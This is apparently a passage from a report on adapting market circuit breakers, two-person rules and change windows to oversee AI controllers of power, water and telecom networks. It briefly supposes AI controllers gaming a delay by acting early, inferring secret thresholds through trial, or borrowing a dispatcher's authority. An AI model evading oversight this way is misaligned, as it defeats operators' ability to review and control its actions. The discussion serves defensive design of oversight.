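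In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5 per cent and closing the market for the day when it fell 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 per cent, and it reached 7 per cent seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

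Two days of trading are not enough to prove a magnet effect, especially since the market had been turbulent the year before. But anyone holding shares when trading reopened had an obvious reason to sell before the market hit the second threshold and closed. Chen told Vereckey that volatile markets such as China's need wider thresholds.

In the 2017 model, historical prices are an unreliable basis for choosing a halt's threshold. Traders have no reason to rush until a halt exists, so past prices underestimate how often it will trigger. An operator who uses old logs to predict how often a waiting rule would delay an AI controller could make the same mistake if the controller or its staff then change their behaviour to avoid the wait.

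### The four US halts of March 2020

The 7 per cent halt took effect four times as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Price quotes were unusually volatile on these days, but after each reopening their volatility soon fell to the level of the surrounding weeks. Every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group also saw no magnet effect, because the index fell further after each halt at 7 per cent but stopped short of 13 per cent.

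That last argument is weak because a magnet effect would show in how fast prices fell before the threshold, and where they settled afterwards is poor evidence of that. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, one of them after one second, so share traders had hardly any time to react to an approaching halt. The market drifted towards the threshold only on 18 March.

According to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022), a World Federation of Exchanges study found that traders held back from aggressive orders before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, so it has an interest in the result. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences.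 It found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but so did trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Chen was more sceptical, telling Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious dysfunction and would probably have coped without the halts.

The halts probably helped a little overall, but they made the reopening rough. Control rooms should expect something similar when a delay ends, especially if several held actions take effect together, and should watch closely in the minutes that follow.

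A pause may also keep problems from spreading. Brugler and Linton (2014) found in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* that suspensions might not improve trading in the suspended share, but did help stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares in a falling market. Delaying one AI controller's action might likewise protect a neighbouring network, even if the review does not improve the action.

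### Pauses that apply only to machines

By 26 June 2026, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, had had five trading halts that year, out of eleven in its history, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The Korea Times counted the year's eighth on 29 July. A halt is triggered when the index falls by 8, 15 or 20 per cent. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains that at the first two thresholds trading stops for 20 minutes, and the exchange then spends 10 minutes collecting orders to set a single price.

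The results have varied. The KOSPI's fall began to ease after the halt on 9 March, according to The Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker* (2026). On 26 June, the index was still down 8.4 per cent more than an hour after trading resumed, according to The Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 8% on Heavy Foreign Selling* (2026).

Korea also has the sidecar, a measure that restricts only program trading, in which computers place the orders. This is the closest market equivalent to a delay that applies to AI controllers but not to human operators. On 23 June, a sidecar stopped program trading for five minutes at about 11:40 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Investors kept selling technology shares, and a full halt followed at 2:33 p.m., The Korea Times reported later that day.

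Sidecars also preceded full halts on 26 June and 28 July. These days cannot be used to estimate how often a sidecar is enough, because no full halt follows when it is. They do show that pausing automated trading does not stop a fall that has other causes. Similarly, delaying an AI controller's command will not stop a heatwave from overloading a power line.

American exchanges will treat overnight trading differently because few people are at their desks. In August 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price bands of 20 per cent between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with an expected start date of 6 December. Reaching a band will not trigger an automatic pause. An exchange may choose to halt a share, but the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends, when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present. A control room has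 a similar problem at 3 a.m. if the only engineer able to judge an unusual plan is at home, since a ten-minute delay would expire before anyone qualified had seen the plan.

### A proposal to slow AI agents in shared markets

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, applied these ideas to AI agents that belong to different organisations but act in the same market. In one of its examples, households use AI agents to choose an energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a huge number of agents switch to it at once. The supplier responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next supplier, and the cycle repeats.

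Reid and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is a mandatory transaction delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, which would give suppliers, regulators and other agents time to respond. The second is a tiered circuit breaker. Monitoring software would measure how closely the agents' actions match across the market, and would limit how often the agents can act, or pause them, if their actions became dangerously similar.

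Reid and colleagues expect the delay to damp the feedback, but a fixed delay may not. Suppose 100,000 agents decide to join a supplier that will raise its price once it has gained 20,000 customers. If they all wait exactly one day, they will all arrive together. If their waits are instead spread randomly and evenly over ten days, and each agent checks the price again before switching, the supplier will have its 20,000 customers after two days and the higher price will deter the rest. The random spread and the second check damp the feedback, and the delay allows time for both.

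A related control, the clearance period, delays completion of a deal so that a person can cancel it. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiations, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A clearance period would let the company withdraw. Withdrawing is easier in commerce than in infrastructure, where a completed action may already have caused physical damage.

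The proposal by Reid and colleagues applies to infrastructure in one case, where grid-management agents draw on a common resource such as a reservoir or the capacity of a transmission line. Each agent takes what its own task needs, and together they exhaust the supply. The circuit breaker would respond to total use, first slowing the agents and finally pausing all of them. Reid and colleagues want to keep its thresholds secret so that agents cannot exploit them. They also point out that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator who ordered such a halt would have.

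### Where the comparison with infrastructure fails

A market halt does not change what shareholders own or physically affect it. A power grid cannot be paused, so an operator can freeze an AI controller's new plan only while faster equipment keeps the grid balanced. Water and rail networks are more like markets because operators can often pause them safely.

A trading halt also stops all traders, whereas a deliberation delay holds one controller while demand and weather change and other controllers keep acting. News may change during a halt, but nobody trades until the market reopens. An auction then combines the orders placed during the pause, so traders who reconsider directly affect the new price. A reviewer who reconsiders a switching plan has no effect on it unless the rule lets that person change or cancel it.

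Trading halts have a clearer trigger than delays based on novelty. Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent, but no single number shows whether an action is unprecedented. A falling index also shows that trouble has already started, while novelty is a reason for caution before anything has gone wrong. The infrastructure equivalent of a falling index would be a rapid drop in spare line capacity or reservoir level. Operators could respond to such a drop by pausing an AI controller's optional actions, but pausing its corrective actions could make the emergency worse.

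A clear trigger does not ensure that separate organisations stop at the same time. In March 2020, CME learned of each trading halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading in its futures about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. A water company cannot undo a flood, so a pause covering several operators' controllers would need an automatic stop signal that the operators had tested together.

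### What a magnet effect would look like in infrastructure

The evidence on magnet effects comes from markets, but an AI controller could also have a reason to act before a delay takes effect. Suppose a delay applies whenever the air temperature exceeds 35 degrees, the highest temperature at which the controller was tested. A controller rewarded in training for fast results might learn to issue commands at 34.5 degrees that it would otherwise have issued later or not at all. A dispatcher who expects the AI's plans to be held all afternoon might approve a doubtful one at noon, or enter the commands by hand to avoid the delay.

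When there are several controllers, acting early to prepare for a pause could trigger it. For example, a reservoir might be 45 per cent full and falling by one point an hour, with refilling due in four hours. It would bottom out at 41 per cent, just above the 40 per cent level at which a rule pauses all AI withdrawals. But if each district's controller fills its local tanks in case the pause comes, and the reservoir falls twice as fast, it would reach 40 per cent in two and a half hours, and the rule would cause a shortage that would not otherwise have happened.

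A good controller should deal with a forecast overload before it becomes urgent, so acting early is not always a fault. To test whether the delay is causing unnecessary early commands, an operator could train two copies of a controller, one with the delay and one without, and run both through the same simulated hot afternoons. If the copy with the delay issues twelve commands an hour between 34 and 35 degrees and the other issues five, the delay is probably causing the extra commands. The operator could then check whether those commands prevented any problem that the other copy had.

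Keeping the thresholds secret would offer limited protection, because a controller that learns by trial could infer a threshold from which of its commands were delayed. Making delays less disruptive is likely to work better. If local tanks may still refill at a reduced rate during the reservoir pause, each district's controller has much less reason to fill them early.

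## Two-person rules

A trading halt or a deliberation delay gives people time to object to an action. A two-person rule goes further by preventing the action until a second person takes part. In its exact form, the rule requires two qualified people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other and neither able to complete the action alone.

Suppose a technician at a water utility has to open a valve that can drain a reservoir. Under a two-person rule, two technicians who both know the valves would go together, and the valve would open only with both their keys. A manager's sign-off on the plan might not prevent a mistake, because the manager may not know the valves well enough to notice one, and the technician could still open the wrong valve afterward. An engineer who checked the log the next morning would find the mistake only after the water was gone.

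### The nuclear-weapons rule

The best-known two-person rule is in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task.

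A US Air Force instruction (2020) adds that both people must have passed a reliability screening programme and that their unit must have designated them for the task. Either must act immediately to stop a wrong procedure, so one person can halt work that requires two. Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person did nothing.

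Under a two-person rule, a technician can still do damage before a colleague reacts. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) stated the aim as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act. The 2020 instruction's aim is only to minimise and detect opportunities for one, which is probably more realistic.

Equipment can enforce the rule more strictly. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that American missile silos have two launch keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. The US Air Force also lets one qualified person watch a certain door during maintenance if crews have removed all critical components from the launch control point and secured the door with two combination locks. No one may know both combinations. An operator could protect a dangerous command the same way by making the switchgear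 require two passwords held by different people.

The Department of Defense manual lets staff depart from the safety rules in an emergency, but even then they may not use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The exemption therefore never covers the worst irreversible act. Infrastructure operators could not copy this exemption directly, because in a flood the irreversible act, such as emptying a reservoir, may be what is needed.

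### What a second person can catch

A two-person rule protects against one person's error, malice or compromise. A second technician can notice that the first has misread a label, refuse to help with sabotage, or withhold a key from an intruder who has stolen the first technician's password.

A two-person rule does not protect against a false belief that both people share. If two dispatchers rely on the same outdated network diagram, they may agree to switch on a line that a crew is repairing, even if both are careful and honest.

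The chance that two checkers both miss an error is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two people each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. But if the second repeats half of the first one's misses, at least 5 per cent of errors get past both. A third independent checker would reduce the 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but a third who is misled by whatever misled the first two would leave the figure at 5 per cent or more.

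Requiring a second person also makes it more likely that a necessary action will not happen. If each of two people is unreachable or wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the time, and these failures are unrelated, a necessary action fails to go ahead 9.75 per cent of the time. A two-person rule therefore suits actions that would do great harm if they were wrong and can be delayed with little harm, but it is poorly suited to actions needed in the last few minutes before a power line overloads.

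### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide most of the evidence on two-person rules, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies and concluded that they offered insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. The four most informative studies point towards a benefit, but each has a serious weakness.

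| Study | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatric wards, 1992 | Randomised trial with 129,234 doses over 46 weeks | 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two | Some error counts relied on voluntary reports |
| Insulin injections, 2016 | Randomised trial with 5,238 injections | 15 per cent lower odds of error with two nurses, not statistically significant | Only the double-checking group reported its own errors |
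| Simulated patient, 2018 | Randomised trial with 43 pairs of nurses | Single-checkers caught a wrong dose 9 per cent of the time and double-checkers 33 per cent | The two groups gave different drugs |
| Finnish hospital, 2015 | Observers watched 1,058 doses | 56 per cent lower odds of error with two nurses | Nobody assigned the checks at random |

Even if the result from the geriatric wards is right, double-checking took a lot of nursing time for each error it prevented. It prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses, or about one per 1,160 doses. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) puts the time for each second check at six to nine minutes. At that rate, preventing one recorded error would take roughly 115 to 175 hours of nursing time. The true figure may be lower, because voluntary reports miss many errors, but Koyama and colleagues note that only about 1 to 4 per cent of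 medication errors cause actual harm.

The results are weak partly because the second check is seldom independent. Westbrook describes an observational study of 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double checks for nearly 70 per cent of the doses, but only 1 per cent of those checks were independent. In 93 per cent, the nurses shared information as they worked, so the second nurse heard what to expect before looking. Error rates were no lower with double-checking.

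People may also try less hard when they share a task. In a simulation by Westbrook and her colleagues, each nurse was 10 per cent less likely to detect a planted error when working in a pair than when checking alone. In the earlier example, the same drop would reduce each checker's detection rate from 90 to 81 per cent. Together they would miss 3.6 per cent of errors instead of 1 per cent, even if they shared no false belief. Independent double-checking still helped experienced nurses in the simulation, but not those with less than five years' experience.

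Removing the rule may do little harm. Westbrook cites an American study of a children's intensive care unit that ended mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. Westbrook co-wrote the 2019 review and belongs to a coalition that wants to end mandatory double checks, so she is not a neutral judge. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees that good studies are scarce, but defends double checks when hospitals use them judiciously.

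A British trial of reducing double checks may give a better answer. It is part of a five-year programme supported by the national health research funder, NIHR (2025), and will assign groups of staff or patients, rather than individuals, to start at different times. A smaller study registered with ISRCTN is first testing whether wards can make the change safely.

These studies mostly tested a rule that covered thousands of routine doses, and staff treated the check itself as routine. The results therefore do not show that a second person is useless. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks when they were interrupted, when no second nurse was free, or when the risk seemed low. It recommends requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and giving staff the time and space to check independently.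 A control room that required two signatures for every switching plan would probably get the same hurried checks. It could avoid this by limiting the rule to unprecedented actions that are also dangerous or hard to reverse.

### Two people in the cockpit

Airlines adopted a looser version of the rule after the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 on 24 March 2015. When the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, including at least one qualified pilot. When one pilot left, a flight attendant usually came in.

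An attendant could let the captain back into the cockpit, and might deter a pilot from trying to crash the aircraft. But few attendants could recognise a wrong autopilot setting, and the pilot could still crash the aircraft alone. The rule therefore met only one condition of a true two-person rule, that two people be present.

EASA relaxed its recommendation in 2016, letting airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. In 2017, German airlines, including Lufthansa, dropped the rule. They argued that it had not made flying safer and had created new risks, because the cockpit door was open for longer when crew members changed places.

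There is little evidence on who was right. Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are so rare that a few years without one would be likely with or without the rule. An infrastructure operator would have the same difficulty judging a two-person rule from its accident record, and would learn more from simulator tests with planted errors.

### Sagan's argument against adding guards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each new guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may also neglect duties they expect others to do, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

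The first danger depends on what each guard can do alone. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help thieves, and a site has 20 guards. If any guard can open the vault alone, thieves need only one insider, and the chance that the site has one is about 2 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for a site with five guards. If opening the vault takes two guards, thieves need at least two insiders, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5,300. The two insiders would also have to find each other and get onto the same shift.

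A two-person rule therefore answers Sagan's point about insiders, provided that none of the people it adds can act alone. The Department of Defense also keeps the number of people in each nuclear operation to the minimum the work requires. Similarly, adding a second AI as a checker gives an attacker another way to control the grid if that AI can send commands to it. If the checker can only object, an attacker who compromises it could still block useful actions but couldn't use it to operate anything.

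Sagan's other two points are harder to answer. The nursing simulation supports his claim that people do less when they share responsibility. Extra risk-taking, his other point, is plausible in a control room, where managers might let an AI controller try bolder plans because somebody will check them. An operator could look for this by comparing the controller's proposed plans and the limits managers set for it before and after adding a second checker.

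### When the first "person" is an AI

An AI controller and a human operator could in principle meet all three conditions. Tests could establish what the controller is qualified to do, and the controller and operator could check each other's orders. The condition that neither can act alone depends on how the system is built. If the AI runs on a workstation where the dispatcher is already logged in, it may be able to use the dispatcher's authority as well as its own, and so may anyone who hacks the AI.

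The harder problem is that people tend to accept what the AI proposes. An operator who reads the AI's plan before thinking about the problem is like the nurse who hears the dose before reading the label. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues described earlier, when the AI's suggestion was wrong and people saw it immediately, they followed it 64 per cent of the time. If operators did the same and 2 per cent of the controller's plans were wrong, about 1.3 per cent of all plans would still be wrong after review. The second person would remove only about a third of the errors, which is much less protection than the name "two-person rule" suggests.

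The operator may also see only what the AI displays. Suppose a faulty sensor shows a reservoir as half full when it is nearly empty. The controller proposes more pumping, and its screen shows the operator the same false level. An attacker who controlled both the plan and the display could mislead the operator in the same way. A reading from a separate gauge would reveal the problem, even to an operator with no special skill at judging pumping plans.

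Many AI agents working at once would strain the arrangement further. One failure that Reid and colleagues expect in systems with several agents is that oversight becomes saturated faster than humans can intervene. If ten agents each need a confirmation every minute, one operator has six seconds per confirmation and ends up approving requests without properly reviewing them.

A low rejection rate does not prove that the human has stopped checking, because the AI's plans may be good. The simulator test described earlier, which mixes flawed plans with sound ones, would show more clearly whether the human is still checking.

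### When the second "person" is also an AI

A second AI could check every plan in seconds without tiring, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 language models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models gave the same answer in 42 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

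Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had made them, so buying from different companies did not remove the problem. In one extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

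The 60 per cent figure covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it is not the share of the first model's errors that the second misses. Suppose an operator has two models choose a remedy separately and holds any case in which they differ. Out of 1,000 cases, the first model is wrong in 100, and the second is also wrong in 50 of those. If they make the same wrong choice in 60 per cent of the 50, then 30 bad remedies pass the check. If each model instead chose at random among three wrong remedies, about 17 would pass.

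Checking an existing plan may be less reliable than solving the problem separately. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company.

A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

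A two-person rule works by veto instead of by majority, so a single correct model could stop a wrong answer. If any of the 15 models could block an answer, a wrong answer would get through on at most 1.6 per cent of questions. But one mistaken model could also block a correct answer, and with 15 models this would happen often. An operator could respond to a veto by holding the action for human review instead of cancelling it.

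Both studies tested language models on exam-style questions. An AI controller based on reinforcement learning may share fewer errors with a language model, and fewer still with a conventional grid simulator that calculates power flows from physical laws. So the best second checker is probably a different kind of system with its own measurements, even if it is less capable overall than another copy of the best model.

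Operators can test whether two checkers are independent by giving both the same set of plans with known flaws, for example 300. If each misses 10 per cent and their errors are unrelated, both should miss the same plan about 3 times. If both miss the same plan 15 times or more, the second checker adds far less protection than it seems to. The US Air Force's 2013 instruction barred two people with only interim certification from forming a team. An operator could similarly refuse to pair two AI systems that are new to its network.

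### Two human checks in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. These AI systems identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

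The rule comes close to the exact definition, because both people must be qualified and neither may approve the match alone. It also requires them to check separately, which the hospital evidence suggests people are most likely to neglect. However, the Act's introductory text says that automatically logging the two verifications may be enough, and that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The Act sets no minimum time for either check, so a log could show two separate approvals without showing that anyone had looked carefully.

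Both people may also make the same mistake as the machine. A face recognition system that searches millions of photographs tends to produce false matches who closely resemble the person being sought, so two humans who compare the same pictures may be misled too. Checking where the suspect was that day would be more independent than comparing the photographs again.

The exceptions are broad. EU or national lawmakers can remove the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. These areas include some of the uses where a wrong match can do the most harm, for instance by leading to an arrest.

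Article 14(5) does not apply to AI that runs power or water networks. A similar clause for AI controllers could cover unprecedented actions that are hard to reverse, but only when the system can stay in a safe hold while two people check the action. Each person should record a decision before seeing the other's, and at least one should use measurements that did not pass through the controller.

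## Change-management windows

Infrastructure operators already delay changes to their control systems through a practice called change management. Engineers install software or change a configuration only after review, and usually only during a change window, a scheduled period of low demand. Change windows apply to planned changes to the control system, such as replacing the program that schedules a city's pumps, whereas a deliberation delay applies to actions the system takes in live operation, such as starting a pump.

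### From request to rollback

Suppose a water utility wants to replace its pump-scheduling software. A typical process has seven steps:

1. An engineer files a request describing the change, the equipment it affects and the reason for it.
2. The engineer or a program rates the risk, which determines how much testing and approval follow.
3. Engineers run the new software on a copy of the control system, using recorded demand.
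4. A colleague, a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes) approves the request.
5. The utility schedules the work for 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, when demand is low and the reservoirs are nearly full.
6. Engineers install the software at one pumping station, then at five, then at the rest.
7. If pressure leaves its normal range, they restore the old software, following a rollback plan they have already tested.

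A utility may also freeze all changes during, for instance, a heatwave or a holiday when few experts are on duty. During a change freeze, the pumps keep running and the control software keeps issuing commands.

Delaying a software update usually does little harm because the old software still works. The main exception is a security patch for a flaw that attackers are already using.

Making changes at a quiet hour limits how many people a failure affects but makes the failure harder to notice. If an exchange carries 600 emergency calls an hour at noon and 20 at 3 a.m., a fault that blocks half of them stops 300 calls an hour at noon but only 10 at night. Ten missing calls can look like an ordinary lull, so engineers working at night need to make test calls instead of waiting for complaints.

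### What CIP-010 requires of grid operators

NERC's standard CIP-010 makes some change management compulsory for the North American high-voltage grid. It covers configuration changes to the computers that control the grid. FERC (2025) has ordered NERC to close gaps in how CIP-010 and related standards deal with risks from suppliers. The version in force is CIP-010-4, and its successor, CIP-010-5, is due to take effect in 2028. CIP-010-5 is one of eleven standards that FERC approved in March 2026, mainly so that utilities can securely run several virtual computers on shared hardware, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

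Under NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a utility must authorise any change that alters how its cyber security controls behave, and afterwards verify that the controls still work. For high-impact systems, chiefly those in the largest control centres, it must also test the change first. It can test on a copy of the system, recording how the copy differs from the original, or on the live system in a way that minimises harm. It must also check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

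The standard waives the advance test in defined emergencies, such as when an engineer is repairing a control system during a disaster, but still requires authorisation.

CIP-010-5 sets no minimum wait and does not require change windows or freezes, so a utility could request, test, authorise and install a change in one afternoon. The tests required by the standard cover only security. If a utility gave its AI controller a new model, it would have to show that passwords, network ports and logs still worked, but not that the new model dispatched power as safely as the old one.

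Even that test might not apply to some model updates. The standard lets each utility define which changes alter its security controls, and a utility could reasonably decide that new weights (the numbers an AI model has learned) do not. The evidence of authorisation that NERC accepts also includes a record authorising a system to automate changes, so one signature could cover a long series of automatic updates.

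### How a risk rating fell before the Rogers outage

On 8 July 2022, Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, lost its mobile, internet and home phone services across the country. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, and full recovery took about 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the failure to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade.

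Rogers at first rated the upgrade high risk and later changes medium. An algorithm that lowered risk ratings after earlier successes then rated the sixth phase low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, examine it more closely or seek approval from higher up. At 4:43 a.m., while tidying the configuration of some routers, they deleted a filter that had kept a flood of routing data away from the core of the network, which began to fail within two minutes.

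The earlier successes were poor evidence about deleting the filter, which Xona Partners consider high risk regardless of the phases before it. Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes would not have proved much. Five phases that each had a 13 per cent chance of failing would still all succeed about half the time. The same mistake could arise in a novelty score for an AI controller if successes with unrelated commands lowered the score.

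Rogers had made several changes in the same window that night, which slowed the recovery because engineers did not know which one to undo. At first they concentrated on the wrong routers. The failure also cut off the people who would have to carry out a rollback, since their remote access and many of their phones ran through the same network. Rogers had to send technicians to its sites, along with SIM cards from other operators, and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

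Some routers can automatically restore their old configuration if the engineer does not confirm a change within a set time. Rogers had not turned this feature on, though Xona Partners is unsure whether it would have prevented the outage. An AI controller's changes could work the same way, taking effect at once but lapsing unless somebody confirmed them. This is safe only if restoring the old settings is safe.

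### How a precaution at Optus blocked emergency calls

On 18 September 2025, a routine upgrade at Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, blocked calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, for almost 14 hours. The Optus board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, reproduces the trade newsletter CommsDay's detailed account of the review.

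According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), Nokia, a contractor, had successfully upgraded the first 15 of 18 firewalls. The sixteenth was of a type that engineers do not normally isolate from traffic, and they had not isolated the six earlier ones of that type. This time an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the firewall "to err on the side of caution".

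Isolation meant locking a gateway that carried calls, which is safe only after somebody has diverted those calls. Optus's request to Nokia did not clearly mention diversion. Nokia staff then chose a 2022 procedure that omitted this step, and three colleagues reviewed it without noticing. Nokia also rated the work "no impact" and urgent, so the work bypassed a deeper engineering review and senior scrutiny by the change board. As at Rogers, a wrong rating removed checks that might have caught the error.

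| Time on 18 September | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Nokia locks the gateway without diverting calls |
| Minutes later | An alert sounds, and Nokia staff attribute it to the planned work |
| About half an hour after that | A second alert sounds, and Optus asks whether the upgrade is the cause, but nobody investigates |
| 10:13 a.m. | The first of five customers reports being unable to reach Triple Zero |
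| 1:31 p.m. | South Australia's ambulance service notifies Optus |
| 1:51 p.m. | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 p.m. | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

Ordinary calls soon moved to other gateways automatically, but emergency calls did not. The staff missed a rise in call failures that appeared in checks after the work. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure concentrated in a few states. Call centre staff did not escalate the five customers' reports because their script focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger.

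During the Optus outage, 150 of 605 attempted emergency calls connected. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* links at least three deaths to the outage, while a Reuters report carried by RNZ (2025) gives the number as two. The communications regulator, ACMA, sued Optus Mobile in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of each of two duties to connect emergency calls, with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 per contravention (ACMA, 2026).

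An earlier fix may have made the outage worse. Optus had cut the time an emergency call keeps trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10, because some Google phones could not reconnect after a failed call. A phone that cannot reach its own network should place an emergency call through another company's. According to TelSoc's account, the shorter time seems to have made a successful switch less likely during the outage, a condition in which nobody had tested the change.

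Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity disputes this, pointing out that the engineer who did the work followed the chosen and reviewed procedure exactly. Schott's review does not explain why staff chose that procedure or why three reviewers missed the gap. The objection is strong, and it affects the remedy. A fourth reviewer reading the same document might well have missed the gap too, but a test call from South Australia after the lock would probably have revealed it within minutes.

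Nokia also spread the work over two nights, locking the gateway on the first and planning the upgrade for the second. According to the review, doing both in a single window would have kept the gateway locked for about six hours. Extra monitoring should continue for as long as the system is in its altered state, even after the engineers have gone home.

Like the NATS shutdown, the precaution at Optus was unprecedented, and a simple comparison with the log of earlier upgrades would have flagged it. It would have escaped review under a rule that let an AI controller isolate equipment on the assumption that isolation is always safe.

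### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had a staged release process, but only for new versions of its main software. CrowdStrike's *Falcon content update preliminary post incident report* describes how those versions went first to the company's own machines and then to early adopters, and how customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

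The faulty file was a "content" update, a set of instructions for detecting threats. Such updates had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send future content updates to a small group of machines first and to monitor the results before sending them to more. A crash appears almost immediately, so even a short first stage would probably have stopped the faulty update from spreading.

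The change process for an AI controller should also cover files that a utility might not think of as software, such as demand forecasts, equipment limits and written instructions to a language model. A wrong limit can change the controller's decisions as much as new code can.

### Whether approval boards prevent failures

After failures like these, companies often add approvals. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by an outside board or senior manager was associated with worse delivery performance. It found no evidence linking such approval to fewer failed changes. DORA attributes these results to slow approval, which leads teams to save up their work and release it in larger, riskier batches. It recommends review by colleagues, automated tests and extra scrutiny for changes flagged early as high risk.

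The finding comes from DORA's 2019 survey, in which about 1,000 technology workers described their own organisations' practices and results. DORA recruited some respondents through other respondents, so the sample was not random. A single survey also cannot establish causation. Companies with fragile systems may set up boards because changes keep failing, which would make the boards look less effective than they are. Most respondents also worked on software, which a team can usually restore quickly, while a utility has no way to recover water that has drained away.

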